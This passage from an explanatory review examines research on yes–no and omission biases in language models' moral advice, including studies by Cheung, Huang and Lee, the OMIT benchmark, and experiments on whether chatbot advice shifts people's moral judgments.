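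However, the mixed figure may be more useful for predicting ordinary advice. People probably tend to ask about the step they are considering, such as "Should I quit?", so answering "no" usually means advising them to do nothing. Lee and colleagues give the example of a patient who needs advice about surgery. A model with an omission bias might recommend going ahead if the operation is already scheduled but advise against arranging it if it is not, although the medical facts are the same. Patients with an appointment will tend to ask whether to cancel it, and those without one will tend to ask whether to book one. A bias towards "no" would then increase the difference between the advice the two groups receive.

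### Everyday dilemmas from Reddit

The dilemmas in the first two studies are far from what most people would ask a chatbot about. For Study 3, which they also preregistered, Cheung and colleagues adapted posts from the Reddit forum "Am I the Asshole?", where people describe a conflict and ask strangers whether they behaved badly. The 491 participants and the models considered whether to help a roommate, spend time with a partner or with friends, and similar questions. The models showed both biases again.

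404 Media reports that the yes–no gap averaged 4.6 percentage points in people and ranged from 9.8 to 33.7 in the four models, about two to seven times the human figure. GPT-4o was one of the four, so its gap was at least 9.8 points. The exception in the earlier version of the paper therefore did not extend to everyday dilemmas, at least for the version of GPT-4o in this study.

The gap also gives a minimum for how often a model's answers contradict each other. Consistent pairs of answers favour the same course under both wordings, so they don't affect the gap. Two "no" answers favour a given course under one wording only, and two "yes" answers favour it only under the other, so the gap is the share of pairs with two "no" answers minus the share with two "yes" answers. The model with a gap of 33.7 points towards "no" must have answered "no" twice in at least a third of pairs.

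Respondents can have a small gap and still be inconsistent. A gap of 4.6 would result if 5% of pairs were "no" twice and almost none were "yes" twice, but also if the shares were 20% and 15.4%, in which case more than a third of pairs would be contradictory. An average gap near zero shows only that respondents have no overall lean towards either word.

404 Media's summary of the questions raises a further doubt, because it contrasts "AITA for doing X?" with "AITA if I don't do X?" (AITA is the forum's abbreviation of its name). Taken literally, these questions are about blame, and someone can consistently answer "no" to both because doing X and not doing X may both be blameless. The examples in the article avoid this problem because the question is what you do.

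### Altruism that requires no act

404 Media also gives figures for questions about helping others, but doesn't say which of the studies they come from. People chose the altruistic option about half the time, whether or not it required them to act. The models also chose it about half the time when it required acting, but 99.25% of the time on average when it meant doing nothing. The omission effect was about 49 percentage points in the models and close to zero in people.

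The description of an amplified human bias doesn't fit these questions very well, because people showed almost no bias on them. That agrees with Yeung, Yay and Feldman's meta-analysis of research on people, which found that omission bias was weaker in decisions than in judgments of blame. In the moral dilemmas of Study 1, however, the participants did prefer inaction, and the models preferred it more strongly.

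The article illustrates the result with an item that begins, "You have a job that you hate but that helps a lot of people." It treats altruism as requiring an act when the question is "Do you quit?" and no act when the question is "Do you stay?" But staying is the altruistic choice and requires no act under either wording, so this pair, like the first roommate pair, doesn't change what happens if you do nothing. Altruism would require an act if, for example, your contract ran out next week unless you signed a new one.

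These results suggest that the models lean towards both altruism and inaction. The two leanings combine when helping requires no act, which would explain the 99.25%, and cancel out when it does, which would explain the roughly even split. If the models only preferred inaction, they would have chosen the altruistic option very rarely when it required an act, because the selfish option then required nothing.

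This affects how to interpret Study 1, where the models scored as more altruistic than people. If altruism required acting in half of a set of questions and doing nothing in the other half, the models would choose altruism about 75% of the time and people about 50%, but the models' whole advantage would come from the second half. The nine collective action problems seem to include both kinds of question. Donating money is an act, while saving water during a drought can consist largely of not using it. A model's overall altruism score therefore depends partly on how many of the questions let it help by doing nothing.

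The figure near 100% also means that the wording could hardly have changed the answers when helping did not require an act. If the same questions produced the yes–no gaps in Study 3, those gaps must have come almost entirely from cases in which helping required an act. A model with an average gap of 20 points could then have had a gap of nearly 40 in those cases.

### What the three studies can support

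Lee and colleagues object that the study uses few scenarios, few model families and only one kind of moral conflict, between utilitarian and deontological options. They add that the scenarios come from research on people and were not selected by an explicit procedure for how likely they were to reveal omission bias. These are fair criticisms of the 13 moral dilemmas, but Lee and colleagues overlook Study 3, which found both biases again in everyday conflicts taken from a forum. The criticisms also affect estimates of the biases' size more than the evidence that the biases exist.

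The four models came from only three companies, with two from OpenAI, and their results ranged so widely, from 9.8 to 33.7 points, that they give little idea of what a fifth model would do. All four are also several generations old. The newest models in Huang's tests from the summer of 2026 include GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, and a percentage measured on Claude 3.5 can't be assumed to apply to them.

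However, the omission result held in three sets of human comparisons, two of them preregistered. Dolan reports that the biases appeared across models, kinds of dilemma and ways of prompting. They did not depend on whether the prompt asked for advice or asked the model to emulate a person's decision. A single odd story or instruction is therefore unlikely to have produced them.

### Whether the advice changes what people decide

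The three studies measured what models recommend, not how people respond to it. Maier told Dolan that it is still an open question whether biased advice sways people's judgments in practice. There is reason to expect some influence, because people in earlier research that Maier cites rated a model's moral advice as slightly more trustworthy and thoughtful than an expert ethicist's.

The experiment that comes closest to an answer predates the study by Cheung and colleagues. Two weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT, Krügel, Ostermaier and Uhl (2023), in *ChatGPT’s inconsistent moral advice influences users’ judgment*, asked it in various ways whether it is right to sacrifice one person to save five, starting a new conversation each time. Some answers favoured the sacrifice and others opposed it, which gave the researchers real advice in both directions. The contradictions are not evidence of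 a yes–no bias, since a chatbot's answers vary even when the question does not.

Krügel and colleagues kept three answers on each side. They showed each participant one answer with either Trolley or Footbridge. Half the versions credited the advice to ChatGPT and half to an unnamed moral advisor. Participants then said whether the sacrifice was right.

In the Footbridge dilemma, 63% of those who read ChatGPT's advice to push thought pushing was right, compared with 25% of those who read its advice not to push. The advice also changed people's judgments in the Trolley dilemma. Telling people that the advice came from a chatbot made little difference in either dilemma.

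Participants underestimated how much the advice influenced them. 80% said they would have made the same judgment without it, yet the judgments they thought they would have made still differed according to the advice they had read. Only 67% estimated that the other participants would have made the same judgment without advice.

The average effect on everyone who read the advice may well have been smaller. Krügel and colleagues recruited 1,851 people but analysed only the 767 (41%) who could correctly name both the advisor and the advice, as they had planned. People who remember advice have probably paid more attention to it, and agreeing with advice may make it easier to remember. The experiment also had no group without advice, so it can't show whether both kinds of advice changed people's judgments or only one did.

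A follow-up, *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), tested whether people respond to the arguments in ChatGPT's advice. When the advice included an argument, 70% of participants who were advised to push thought pushing was right, compared with 27% of those who were given the opposite advice. When the advice to push included no argument, 77% thought pushing was right, which was not reliably different from 70%. If advice works as well without an argument, then a "no" that results only from a question's wording could also influence people, even if the model gives no good argument for it.

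Ikeda (2024), in *Inconsistent advice by ChatGPT influences decision making in various areas*, added a comparison with people who had received no advice. Of 111 Japanese participants without advice, 50.5% approved of diverting the trolley and 22.5% of pushing the stranger. In a second study, 1,814 other people read advice written by GPT-4. Ikeda had selected this advice so that the arguments on both sides were about equally persuasive. It shifted judgments in Trolley but had no significant effect in Footbridge, where Krügel and colleagues had found a difference of 38 points.

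Chance probably doesn't explain this conflict, because Ikeda had about 100 people in each condition, enough to detect a shift of that size. Ikeda suggests that advice doesn't sway people's judgment when an act, such as pushing someone to their death, provokes strong negative emotions. But this doesn't explain why the American participants changed their minds about the same act. The difference in countries might explain the conflict, as might Krügel and colleagues' decision to exclude everyone who had misremembered the advice. Ikeda also found that people who have trouble making decisions, and often reconsider them, were more open to advice from both ChatGPT and experts, but that trust in AI made no such difference.

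In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), older people gave a moral judgment and then read a model's argument against it. About 32% reversed their judgment in the switch version of the trolley problem and 37% in the Footbridge version. The paper compares this with earlier findings that people typically give others' advice a weight of 20% to 30%. The comparison is weak, because the weight someone gives to advice is a different quantity from the share of people who change sides. The paper also acknowledges that the experiment can't show that the model mattered, because no group read the same arguments from a person.

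In *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), participants interacted with a model that researchers had set up to follow either deontological or utilitarian principles. Compared with a control group, those who used the deontological model leaned more towards deontology (d = 0.77) and less towards utilitarianism (d = −0.75). The utilitarian model raised utilitarian leanings (d = 0.67) but did not significantly lower deontological ones. These effects were fairly large and extended beyond a single case. However, a model that argues for a principle gives people something they can apply to other problems, whereas a model with a yes–no bias recommends opposite courses of action depending on how the question is worded, so its users may have no general view to absorb.

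People may also resist advice that they think comes from a machine. In personal dilemmas such as Footbridge, the 153 participants in *A moral Turing test* agreed more with judgments by models in the GPT-3.5 family than with human ones, yet they agreed less with any judgment they believed a machine had written. Krügel and colleagues, by contrast, found that disclosing the source barely matters. Their result is better evidence of a label's effect because they assigned the label at random. Participants in *A moral Turing test* had to guess the source, and some may have guessed "machine" because they disliked the judgment.

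Most of the evidence comes from single laboratory encounters with one dilemma, a limitation that *Robots in the moral loop* identifies and nearly all of this research shares. The same paper reports that observers blame people more for harmful acts, but robots more for harmful inaction. If this carries over to advice, a model that recommends doing nothing might lose its users' trust sooner than a human advisor who recommended the same, though no experiment described here tested that.

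A rough calculation shows how much the biases could matter if people follow the advice. Suppose one wording makes a model recommend helping g percentage points more often than another, and people are e points more likely to help after reading a recommendation to help than after reading one against it. The first wording will then lead g × e / 100 more people in every hundred to help. If e is 38, the effect found in Footbridge, the yes–no gaps in Study 3 would produce differences of about 4 to 13 points between users who worded the same question differently. The 49-point omission effect would produce a difference of about 19 points.

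These figures are closer to an upper limit than to an estimate. They combine a result about everyday dilemmas with one about Footbridge, where Ikeda found no significant effect of advice. They also depend on the assumption that users respond to a chatbot's verdict on their own lives as participants did to a transcript about a trolley. A direct test would randomly assign people one of two wordings, let half of each group consult a model before deciding, and check whether the wording affects decisions more among those who consulted it.

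## What a "no" answer reflects: the judgment, the word or its place in the question

Survey researchers have long known that people usually lean towards agreement, whereas Cheung and colleagues found that most models lean towards "no". The human tendency to endorse a statement whatever it says is called acquiescence bias, and *Acquiescence Bias in Large Language Models* (Braun, 2025) cites an estimate of about 10% for its size. One explanation is that people don't like to contradict the authority they imagine behind a questionnaire.

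The order of the options and the choice of verb also affect people's answers. People tend to favour the options listed first in a written survey and the last ones when the options are read aloud. More people say that something should not be allowed than say that it should be forbidden, although the two policies are the same.

Effects like these could also shape a model's answers. When asked "Do you approve? Answer yes or no," a model might answer "no" because it disapproves of the course of action, because it tends to produce the word "no," or because it tends to choose the last option.

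### Whether models tend to disagree

Braun gave five models, including GPT-4o, nine classification tasks on legal texts, such as deciding whether a sentence is a definition. Each question had a neutral version, which offered two options, and four versions that required "yes" or "no", including "Do you agree that...?" and "Do you disagree that...?" In English, switching from the neutral version to a plain yes/no question made all five models choose the second option more often, by 31% to 203%. The German and Polish results showed no clear pattern. Braun concludes that models answering in English lean towards the word "no", whether it expresses agreement or disagreement.

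The paper's counts support that conclusion less than the summary suggests. A consistent model would answer "yes" to exactly one of "Do you agree?" and "Do you disagree?", so half of its answers to the two questions would be "yes". In English, four of the models leaned towards "yes", giving that answer 60% to 65% of the time, while GPT-4o gave it 49% of the time.

Braun arrived at the opposite result by comparing answers that mean different things. For the smaller of two Llama models, Braun reports that "no" answers to the "disagree" question were 190% higher than the neutral figure, at 1,390 against 479. But answering "no" to that question means choosing the first option, and 479 is the neutral figure for the second. The neutral figure for the first option was 2,915, so choices of that option fell by more than half.

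These counts don't establish a lean towards "yes" either. A question containing "disagree" is easy to misread, and a model might answer "no" to mean that the sentence is not a definition. The neutral version is also an imperfect baseline because it always listed the same option first. If models favoured that option for its position, removing the list would look like a new lean towards "no".

Other researchers have found leanings that vary with the question format and the model. *A Multifaceted Analysis of Negative Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) tests the same factual knowledge with yes/no and multiple-choice questions, and defines negative bias as a stronger tendency to answer negatively in the yes/no format. The bias score is half the difference between a model's leanings in the two formats, so a model that is merely sceptical would lean equally towards "no" in both and score zero.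 The paper concludes that the bias depends more on the form of a negative answer than on its content.

*Benchmarking LLM Competence on Logical Inference over Probability Operators* (2026) finds that some models lean strongly towards "yes" and others towards "no", including current models that reason before answering. Its scoring gives zero to a model that always answers with the same word. The paper also describes earlier work showing that models favour words that are common or that appeared recently in the prompt. In 2021, Zhao and colleagues corrected for this by measuring a model's lean on an input with no content and dividing it out, which made the model's answers much more accurate.

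### "Yes" and "no" in six languages

Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, asked eight newer models moral questions in English, Chinese, German, Japanese, Korean and French. They collected 1.1 million replies about up to 105 short stories, most of them from a published set that people had rated for wrongness. Each question had two versions with opposite terms, such as "wrong" and "right".

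When the models had to begin their answers with "yes" or "no", they leaned towards "no" in all 48 combinations of model and language. On average, about 61% of their clear answers were "no", compared with the 50% that a consistent model would give. How strongly they leaned depended more on the combination of model and language than on either alone.

In another condition, the models picked a letter that stood for a full statement, such as "I oppose what Elsa did" or "I support what Elsa did". They chose the statement listed second slightly more often, about 55% of the time. They also favoured the statement that repeated the question's term, again in every combination. If the question was whether Elsa's act was wrong, that statement matched a "yes" answer. A general tendency to disagree would have pushed the models towards the other statement, so their lean towards "no" seems to come from the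 word "no" itself. However, they may have favoured the repeated term because they were echoing the prompt rather than agreeing with it.

Negative questions cause a separate problem because people don't all answer them the same way. After a neutral negative question in Japanese, such as "Do you not agree?", *hai* ("yes") confirms that the speaker does not agree. German and French have words for contradicting the negative, *doch* and *si*. In English, either "yes" or "no" can mean that the speaker does not agree.

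Huang and colleagues classified each reply twice, once by its opening word and once by the whole sentence. The two classifications conflicted in 3.3% of replies to ordinary questions and 31.3% of replies to negative ones. In the English replies, "yes" after "Don't you think...?" nearly always introduced a sentence that agreed, while "yes" after "Do you not agree...?" usually introduced one that did not. A researcher who counted only opening words would therefore record many changes of judgment that never happened.

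The whole-sentence readings depend on another model, Claude Sonnet 5. Human readers agreed with it on 95.5% of 400 replies in four languages, but nobody checked its readings of the Korean or French replies.

### Measuring the stance without "yes" or "no"

Huang, first author on the six-language study, examined the possible causes of a "no" answer in more detail, using 20 English dilemmas. Nineteen of the stories are taken word for word from Cheung and colleagues. Huang tested ten Claude, GPT and Gemini models with various reasoning settings, for a total of 23 configurations and 1.35 million requests.

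Huang first estimated each model's stance, meaning how far it favours one course over the other, apart from any effects of the answer format. The model rated how acceptable each course was, using two scales (0 to 10 and 0 to 100) and three wordings. The high end of the scale meant "acceptable" in half of the questions and "unacceptable" in the other half, so any tendency to choose high numbers cancels out.

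The stance, θ, is the average difference between a model's ratings of the cost-benefit option and the rule option, with each rating converted to a scale from 0 to 1. If a model gives the cost-benefit option 7 out of 10 and the rule option 4, θ is 0.7 − 0.4 = 0.3. A value of 1 means complete support for the cost-benefit option, and −1 means complete support for the rule option.

The ratings were fairly stable across equivalent forms of the question. θ typically varied by 0.10 to 0.21 between forms, while the stances on different dilemmas were spread over at least 1.35 of the scale's 2 units. Most of the inconsistency appears only when the wording changes, since random variation between repeats of the same prompt accounted for only about 10% of the variance between forms in the median configuration.

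The ratings also showed a real moral disagreement between the models. Gemini 3 Flash strongly favoured the cost-benefit option in several dilemmas where the other models rejected it. In one, its stance was +0.99, while the other models averaged −0.67. Gemini's written explanations and free-text decisions supported the same option, so the answer format can't explain the difference.

### Separating the word from its position

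Huang then asked the models for "yes" or "no", changing a single word between the two versions of each question: "Do you approve?" became "Do you oppose?" Let p₊ be the probability that a model favours the cost-benefit option when asked whether it approves of that option, which means answering "yes". Let p₋ be the probability that it favours the same option when asked whether it opposes it, which means answering "no". Two quantities follow:

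- Stance in the yes/no format: p₊ + p₋ − 1
- Bias: p₊ − p₋

Suppose a model favours the cost-benefit option 30% of the time when asked whether it approves and 70% when asked whether it opposes. Its stance is 0.3 + 0.7 − 1 = 0, so it favours neither course overall. Its bias is 0.3 − 0.7 = −0.4, so it leans towards "no". The bias equals the share of "yes" answers across the two questions (30%) minus the share of "no" answers (70%).

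The instruction "Answer only with yes or no" puts "no" last, so this bias combines the effects of the word and its position. Huang therefore repeated both questions with "no" first. If the word's effect is W and the position's effect is P, the bias is W + P when "yes" comes first and W − P when "no" comes first. W is half the sum of the two measured biases, and P is half their difference.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had the largest bias, −0.91 with "yes" first. It answered "no" about 95% of the time, whether asked if it approved or if it opposed. In Huang's split, −0.70 of this bias comes from the word "no" and −0.21 from its position. This implies that putting "no" first would shrink the bias to about −0.48, a reduction of less than half.

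The position figure for this model is somewhat uncertain because, when "no" was listed first, many of its replies were refusals or did not begin with a clear "yes" or "no", and only 43% of the planned sets of four answers were complete. The missing replies could have changed the split, but would not affect the finding that the model nearly always said "no" in the ordinary order.

The next table gives Huang's results for some of the configurations. Negative numbers in the first three columns indicate a lean towards "no" or the last option. The final column comes from the test with letters, described below.

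| Model and reasoning setting | Bias with "yes" first | From the word | From the position | Verdict attachment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, off | −0.91 | −0.70 | −0.21 | +0.04 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, on | −0.22 | −0.15 | −0.07 | −0.09 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, off | −0.74 | −0.40 | −0.33 | +0.04 |
| Claude Opus 5, off | −0.32 | −0.23 | −0.09 | +0.05 |
| Claude Opus 5, maximum | −0.04 | −0.06 | +0.02 | −0.02 |
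| Claude Sonnet 5, off | +0.07 | +0.11 | −0.04 | +0.26 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, off | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.01 | +0.22 |
| GPT-5.4 mini, low | +0.19 | +0.18 | +0.01 | +0.32 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna, off | −0.08 | −0.03 | −0.05 | +0.42 |
| Gemini 3 Flash, high | −0.03 | −0.06 | +0.03 | −0.02 |

Some Claude models leaned strongly towards "no", and no other models did. Claude Sonnet 5 leaned slightly towards "yes" here, but it leaned towards "no" in every language of the later study, where the questions were about whether someone else's act was wrong. The direction of a model's yes–no bias can therefore change with the kind of question.

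### Replacing the words with letters

Even with the order balanced, the models' bias towards "no" may reflect a preference for the word itself or a tendency to answer in the negative, whatever word expresses that. In a third test, Huang had the models reply with a letter, for example "A" for yes and "B" for no. Half of the prompts swapped the meanings of the letters, half reversed their order, and half asked whether the model opposed the course of action instead of whether it approved. Combining these changes gave eight versions of each question.

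Averaging over all eight cancels any preference for a letter or a position. This leaves verdict attachment, a tendency to choose the answer that means "yes" or the one that means "no", whatever symbol stands for it. The measure is the share of affirmative answers minus the share of negative ones.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning had a verdict attachment of only +0.04, so its lean towards "no" largely disappeared when a letter replaced the word. Instead, it chose one of the two letters about 70% of the time, whatever the letter meant. This estimate uses only 11 dilemmas because too many replies were missing for the others.

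The result also helps answer an earlier objection, that a model might answer "no" to both questions because it neither approves nor opposes. A neutral model should reject both whether it replies with words or letters, but Sonnet 4.5 did so consistently only when it replied with words.

GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning showed the reverse pattern. In the ordinary yes/no format, its bias was −0.08, with a 95% interval that included zero, so this result alone could have made it look consistent. With letters, its verdict attachment was +0.42, meaning that about 71% of its answers were affirmative. It tended to say that it both approved of and opposed the same course of action, which resembles acquiescence in people. This lean toward affirmative answers appeared with all five sets of labels Huang tried, including numbers and Chinese words, and at all three reasoning settings, though it was as low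 as +0.16 in some cases.

It isn't clear why the ordinary format hid this bias towards affirming. A bias towards the word "no" might have cancelled it out. But Luna favoured "I do" when the labels were "I do" and "I do not", which makes a bias towards negative words less likely. The bias towards affirming may instead arise when the model has to translate its answer into a symbol. If so, it would matter for automated tests that use letters, but much less for ordinary conversation.

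A further test by Huang suggests that Luna's verdict attachment also depends on how the question is reversed. When Huang replaced the whole question, as Cheung and colleagues usually had, instead of just the verb, it fell from +0.42 to +0.13 with the letters A and B, and from +0.38 to +0.07 with the numbers 1 and 2. Neither of the smaller values was reliably different from zero. In the yes/no format, Luna's pull towards "no" went from almost none to −0.29.

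Replacing the whole question also increased the bias in two Claude models without reasoning, from −0.74 to −0.94 in Haiku 4.5 and from −0.91 to −0.96 in Sonnet 4.5. The approve/oppose version may therefore understate the bias users would see when they ask about an action or its opposite.

These results changed the paper's main claim. The July 2026 title attributed the yes–no bias to answer order and wording, "not shifts in moral judgment", and Huang reported a verdict attachment of about zero in every leading model tested. The November version, *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, covers more models, including Luna, and reports the attachment of +0.42.

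The July title still holds in one sense, because a model that both approves of and opposes the same course of action has not moved towards either side of the dilemma. Even verdict attachment is therefore not a change of moral view. But order and wording no longer explain every model's answers.

### Why a firm stance can hide the bias

Huang's explanation of why easy dilemmas hide a bias uses a logistic model, a standard way of turning a position on a continuous scale into the probability of one of two answers:

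p± = σ((θ ± m) / s), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

Here θ is the stance from the ratings, and m is how far the wording shifts it. A positive m is a lean towards "yes" and a negative m a lean towards "no". The value s determines how sharply the answer changes as the stance moves, and a small s means that the model switches abruptly from one option to the other. If m and s are both 0.2, the same susceptibility produces very different gaps:

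| Stance θ | p₊ | p₋ | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 73% | 27% | 46 points |
| 0.4 | 95% | 73% | 22 points |
| 0.8 | 99% | 95% | 4 points |

A model's average bias therefore depends on which dilemmas the researcher chose. Two models with the same m would score differently if most of the dilemmas were easy for only one of them, and a model could pass a test with one set of dilemmas but fail with another.

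The formula also implies that a model's majority answer will change with the wording, and so contradict itself, whenever its stance on a dilemma is closer to zero than m is. For Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning, m for the word effect is about −0.42, so any dilemma with a stance between −0.42 and +0.42 should produce contradictory answers. For Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning, m is about −0.88, although this estimate is very imprecise, and the corresponding range includes all but one of the 18 dilemmas.

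The quantity s measures how closely a model's yes/no answer follows the model's own rating. It is distinct from the sampling temperature, although both affect how predictable the answers are. Huang compared the two in two small open-weight models, whose answer probabilities researchers can read directly. The temperature estimated from the models' answers was 1.00 for one and 0.90 for the other, close to the setting of 1. Their values of s were about 0.3 and fell by roughly half when the models reasoned first.

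Huang also used the logistic model to predict Haiku 4.5's biases on ten new dilemmas before looking at its yes/no answers. The predicted word effect was −0.44, and the observed effect was −0.49. The predicted position effect was −0.37, and the observed effect was −0.32.

These averages are close, but predictions for individual dilemmas were poor, with correlations of 0.20 for the word effect and 0.39 for position. Reusing the average position effect from the first 20 stories, −0.33, would have been more accurate than the formula. The logistic model explains well why firm stances hide a bias, but it can't yet predict which questions will get contradictory advice.

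### What reasoning changed

Several Claude models became much more consistent when they reasoned before answering. The bias shrank from −0.91 to −0.22 in Sonnet 4.5 and from −0.32 to −0.04 in Opus 5. In Sonnet 4.6, the position effect almost vanished at the maximum setting, but the tendency to choose the word "no" remained.

Reasoning did not help every model. GPT-5.4 mini had almost no bias without reasoning, but leaned towards "yes" by 0.19 at low effort and by 0.11 at high effort. Luna's verdict attachment fell from +0.42 to about +0.23 at high effort, but its small bias in the ordinary format hardly changed.

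A model's reasoning setting is also a poor guide to how much it reasons. At low effort, Sonnet 4.6 produced no reasoning in 96.5% of requests. When Huang gave it a budget of 8,000 tokens (words or fragments of words), it typically used seven. The "reasoning on" and "reasoning off" conditions may therefore be nearly identical, and a study that reports only the setting could wrongly conclude that reasoning has no effect.

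### Answers in the model's own words

The simplest way to avoid a bias towards an answer word is to let the model answer in free text. Huang collected such answers from 21 of the configurations. An Anthropic model and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was also one of the models tested, classified the 23,035 replies. The two judges agreed on 99.3% of the replies that both scored, and on 99.2% when GPT-5.5's own replies were left out. They disagreed only about whether a model had committed to a course of action, never about which one.

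Huang personally checked 120 replies, chosen because they were hard to classify. Huang agreed with one judge on 88% of them and with the other on 78%, and nearly all the disagreements were again about whether the model had committed to a choice. Automatic judges therefore seem reliable at identifying which course a model chose, but less reliable at deciding whether a hesitant reply counts as a choice. Such replies were rare, since both judges found a clear commitment in 97.5% of cases. The prompt had told the models that they must decide, so this figure doesn't show how often they would commit without that instruction.

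Within each configuration, Huang compared the free-text choices with the stances from the ratings, dilemma by dilemma, and found a median correlation of 0.87. Two very different methods thus put the dilemmas in much the same order, from those where the model favours the rule to those where it favours the greater good. But the correlation would stay high even if one method shifted every answer in the same direction, so it doesn't show that free text is unbiased.

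Free-text answers remove a model's bias toward the word "yes" or "no", but not its omission bias, because the model can still express a preference for inaction in a full sentence.

### How precise the estimates are

Huang's main estimates leave out two of the 20 dilemmas, both about a vet, because several Claude configurations refused to answer them. With at most 18 dilemmas left, the margins of error are somewhat too narrow. In Huang's simulations, the 95% intervals contained the true value about 90% of the time. This hardly matters for a bias of −0.91, but it makes many of the values near zero uncertain.

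The results may also go out of date even if the model's name stays the same. Huang compared answers from Sonnet 4.6 in June and August 2026 and found that one measure of the order effect had roughly halved, from −0.18 to −0.09. The lean towards "no" on the same questions was −0.27 both times. A single consistency score could have missed the change.

All the human data come from Cheung and colleagues. Huang calculates that their participants' choices moved by about 12 percentage points on average when the question changed, but did not lean towards "no" overall. Each participant answered only once, so the data can't show whether individuals would contradict themselves. The participants also didn't answer with arbitrary letters, so it is unknown whether people would show the same verdict attachment as Luna on these dilemmas.

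## Later measurements of omission bias, and prompts meant to reduce it

Huang's tests reverse the wording of a question but not the default, so they can't detect a preference for inaction. OMIT, an October 2026 benchmark by Lee and colleagues, reverses the default in 218 scenarios but not the wording, so answering "no" always means doing nothing.

### How the scenarios were chosen

Lee and colleagues started with the 680 moral scenarios in the most ambiguous category of MoralChoice, a collection that Scherrer and colleagues released in 2023. They had OpenAI's GPT-5 rewrite nearly all of them as pairs, each with an action frame and an omission frame. Both frames had to contain the same people and the same two outcomes, so the friend is present in both versions of the deer scenario.

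A sample pair in GPT-5's instructions concerns an old debt to a relative who has become successful while you struggle for money. In the action frame, you haven't started repaying the debt, and the question is whether you will. In the omission frame, your bank transfer will go through tomorrow morning, and the question is whether you will cancel it. The instructions also barred GPT-5 from making the other person in a story your boss or another superior, because deference to authority might then lead a model to answer "no".

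This produced 657 usable pairs. A smaller model, GPT-4.1 mini, then answered each pair as each of five moral philosophers: a utilitarian, a Kantian deontologist, a virtue ethicist (who asks what a person of good character would do), a care ethicist (who puts relationships and dependants first) and a contractualist (who looks for the choice that nobody affected could reasonably reject). Lee and colleagues kept the 218 scenarios in which at least one persona favoured the same outcome in both frames and at least one other consistently favoured the opposite outcome.

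They had criticised Cheung and colleagues for testing only the conflict between utilitarianism and deontology. OMIT covers ten kinds of conflict, but utilitarianism and deontology support opposite choices in 166 of its scenarios (76%).

The eight models in the main test answered "no" in both frames in an average of 30% of the selected scenarios, compared with 17% in a random sample of all 657 and 12% in a sample of the rejected ones. Choosing the longest scenarios instead had no reliable effect, and choosing those with the most kinds of harm had only a small one. Lee and colleagues take this as evidence that the panel finds scenarios that expose omission bias. The results also fit Huang's explanation of why firm stances hide a bias, since scenarios that divide the philosophers are probably close calls for a model too. Because the scenarios were selected this way, 30% is not an estimate of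 how often models answer "no" in both frames on moral questions in general.

A second piece of evidence for the panel is weaker. Models more often answered "no" to both framings when the personas' answers were more varied. Lee and colleagues define "strong disagreement" as the five personas giving three different pairs of answers. Only two pairs are consistent across framings, so at least one persona must have answered "no" twice or "yes" twice, changing its preferred outcome between framings. The trend may therefore show only that scenarios GPT-4.1 mini answers inconsistently are also hard for other models to answer consistently.

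### Results for thirteen models

For each model, Lee and colleagues report the percentage of answer pairs that are both "no" (the omission bias rate), both "yes" (the action bias rate) or frame-consistent, which together add up to 100%. The table includes five models that they added in an appendix. Its last column is the omission bias rate minus the action bias rate.

| Model | "No" twice | "Yes" twice | Frame-consistent | Difference (points) |
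|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 55.0% | 0.9% | 44.0% | +54.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49.1% | 5.0% | 45.9% | +44.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.0% | 2.3% | 52.8% | +42.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 29.8% | 4.6% | 65.6% | +25.2 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 27.4% | 8.4% | 64.2% | +19.0 |
| GLM-4.6 (added) | 25.2% | 2.3% | 72.5% | +22.9 |
| DeepSeek Chat (added) | 22.0% | 1.8% | 76.2% | +20.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 (added) | 17.9% | 0.5% | 81.7% | +17.4 |
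| Qwen3.5 27B | 16.5% | 1.4% | 82.1% | +15.1 |
| Grok 4.3 (added) | 11.9% | 14.7% | 73.4% | −2.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 11.0% | 4.6% | 84.4% | +6.4 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 6.3% | 22.7% | 71.0% | −16.4 |
| GPT-4o (added) | 6.0% | 8.7% | 85.3% | −2.7 |

In the main test, the omission bias rate ranged from 6.3% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55.0% for Gemma 3 12B. The number before "B" is a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. In all three model families tested at two sizes, the larger model gave two "no" answers less often. The rate fell by 25 percentage points for Gemma, 38 for Llama and 11 for Qwen, and consistent answers rose by at least 18 points in each family.

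Lee and colleagues don't treat this as a general law, because models in the same family can also differ in their training. The cause is also uncertain. Larger models may have a weaker bias toward inaction or the word "no", or they may favor one answer to these dilemmas more strongly, so that an equally strong bias would affect their answers less.

### What "no" in both frames measures

A program that printed "no" in reply to everything would get an omission bias rate of 100% without having any preference about action.

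The rates can be related to the two biases exactly. Write NN for the share of scenarios with "no" twice and YY for the share with "yes" twice. Write YN for the share with "yes" in the action frame and "no" in the omission frame, which in the deer scenario means favouring the quick death both times. Then:

- Support for the quick death in the action frame: YY + YN
- Support for the quick death in the omission frame: NN + YN
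- Rise in support from the first frame to the second: NN − YY

The same subtraction works for the other outcome and for every other scenario. So the last column of the table shows how much more often a model chooses an outcome when it results from doing nothing and answering "no" than when it requires acting and answering "yes". Both the behavior and the answer word change between the two cases, as they did in the comparison that gave a 50-point gap in the four-question deer example.

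Gemma 3 12B's 54 points could therefore come from a preference for inaction, a lean towards "no" or any mixture of the two. GPT-4o's figure is near zero, but the model could still have both biases, with a preference for inaction offsetting a lean towards "yes". Cheung and colleagues found a lean towards inaction across the four models they studied, including GPT-4o. On OMIT, GPT-4o gave two "yes" answers slightly more often than two "no" answers.

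In Huang's test without reasoning, Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "no" about 95% of the time, whichever way the question was phrased. At that rate, it would have answered "no" to both questions in about 90% of OMIT's scenarios, but it did so in fewer than 20%. The two tests used different stories and prompts, and perhaps different reasoning settings. Whatever the reason, a model's tendency to answer "no" on one set of dilemmas can be a very poor predictor of its tendency on another.

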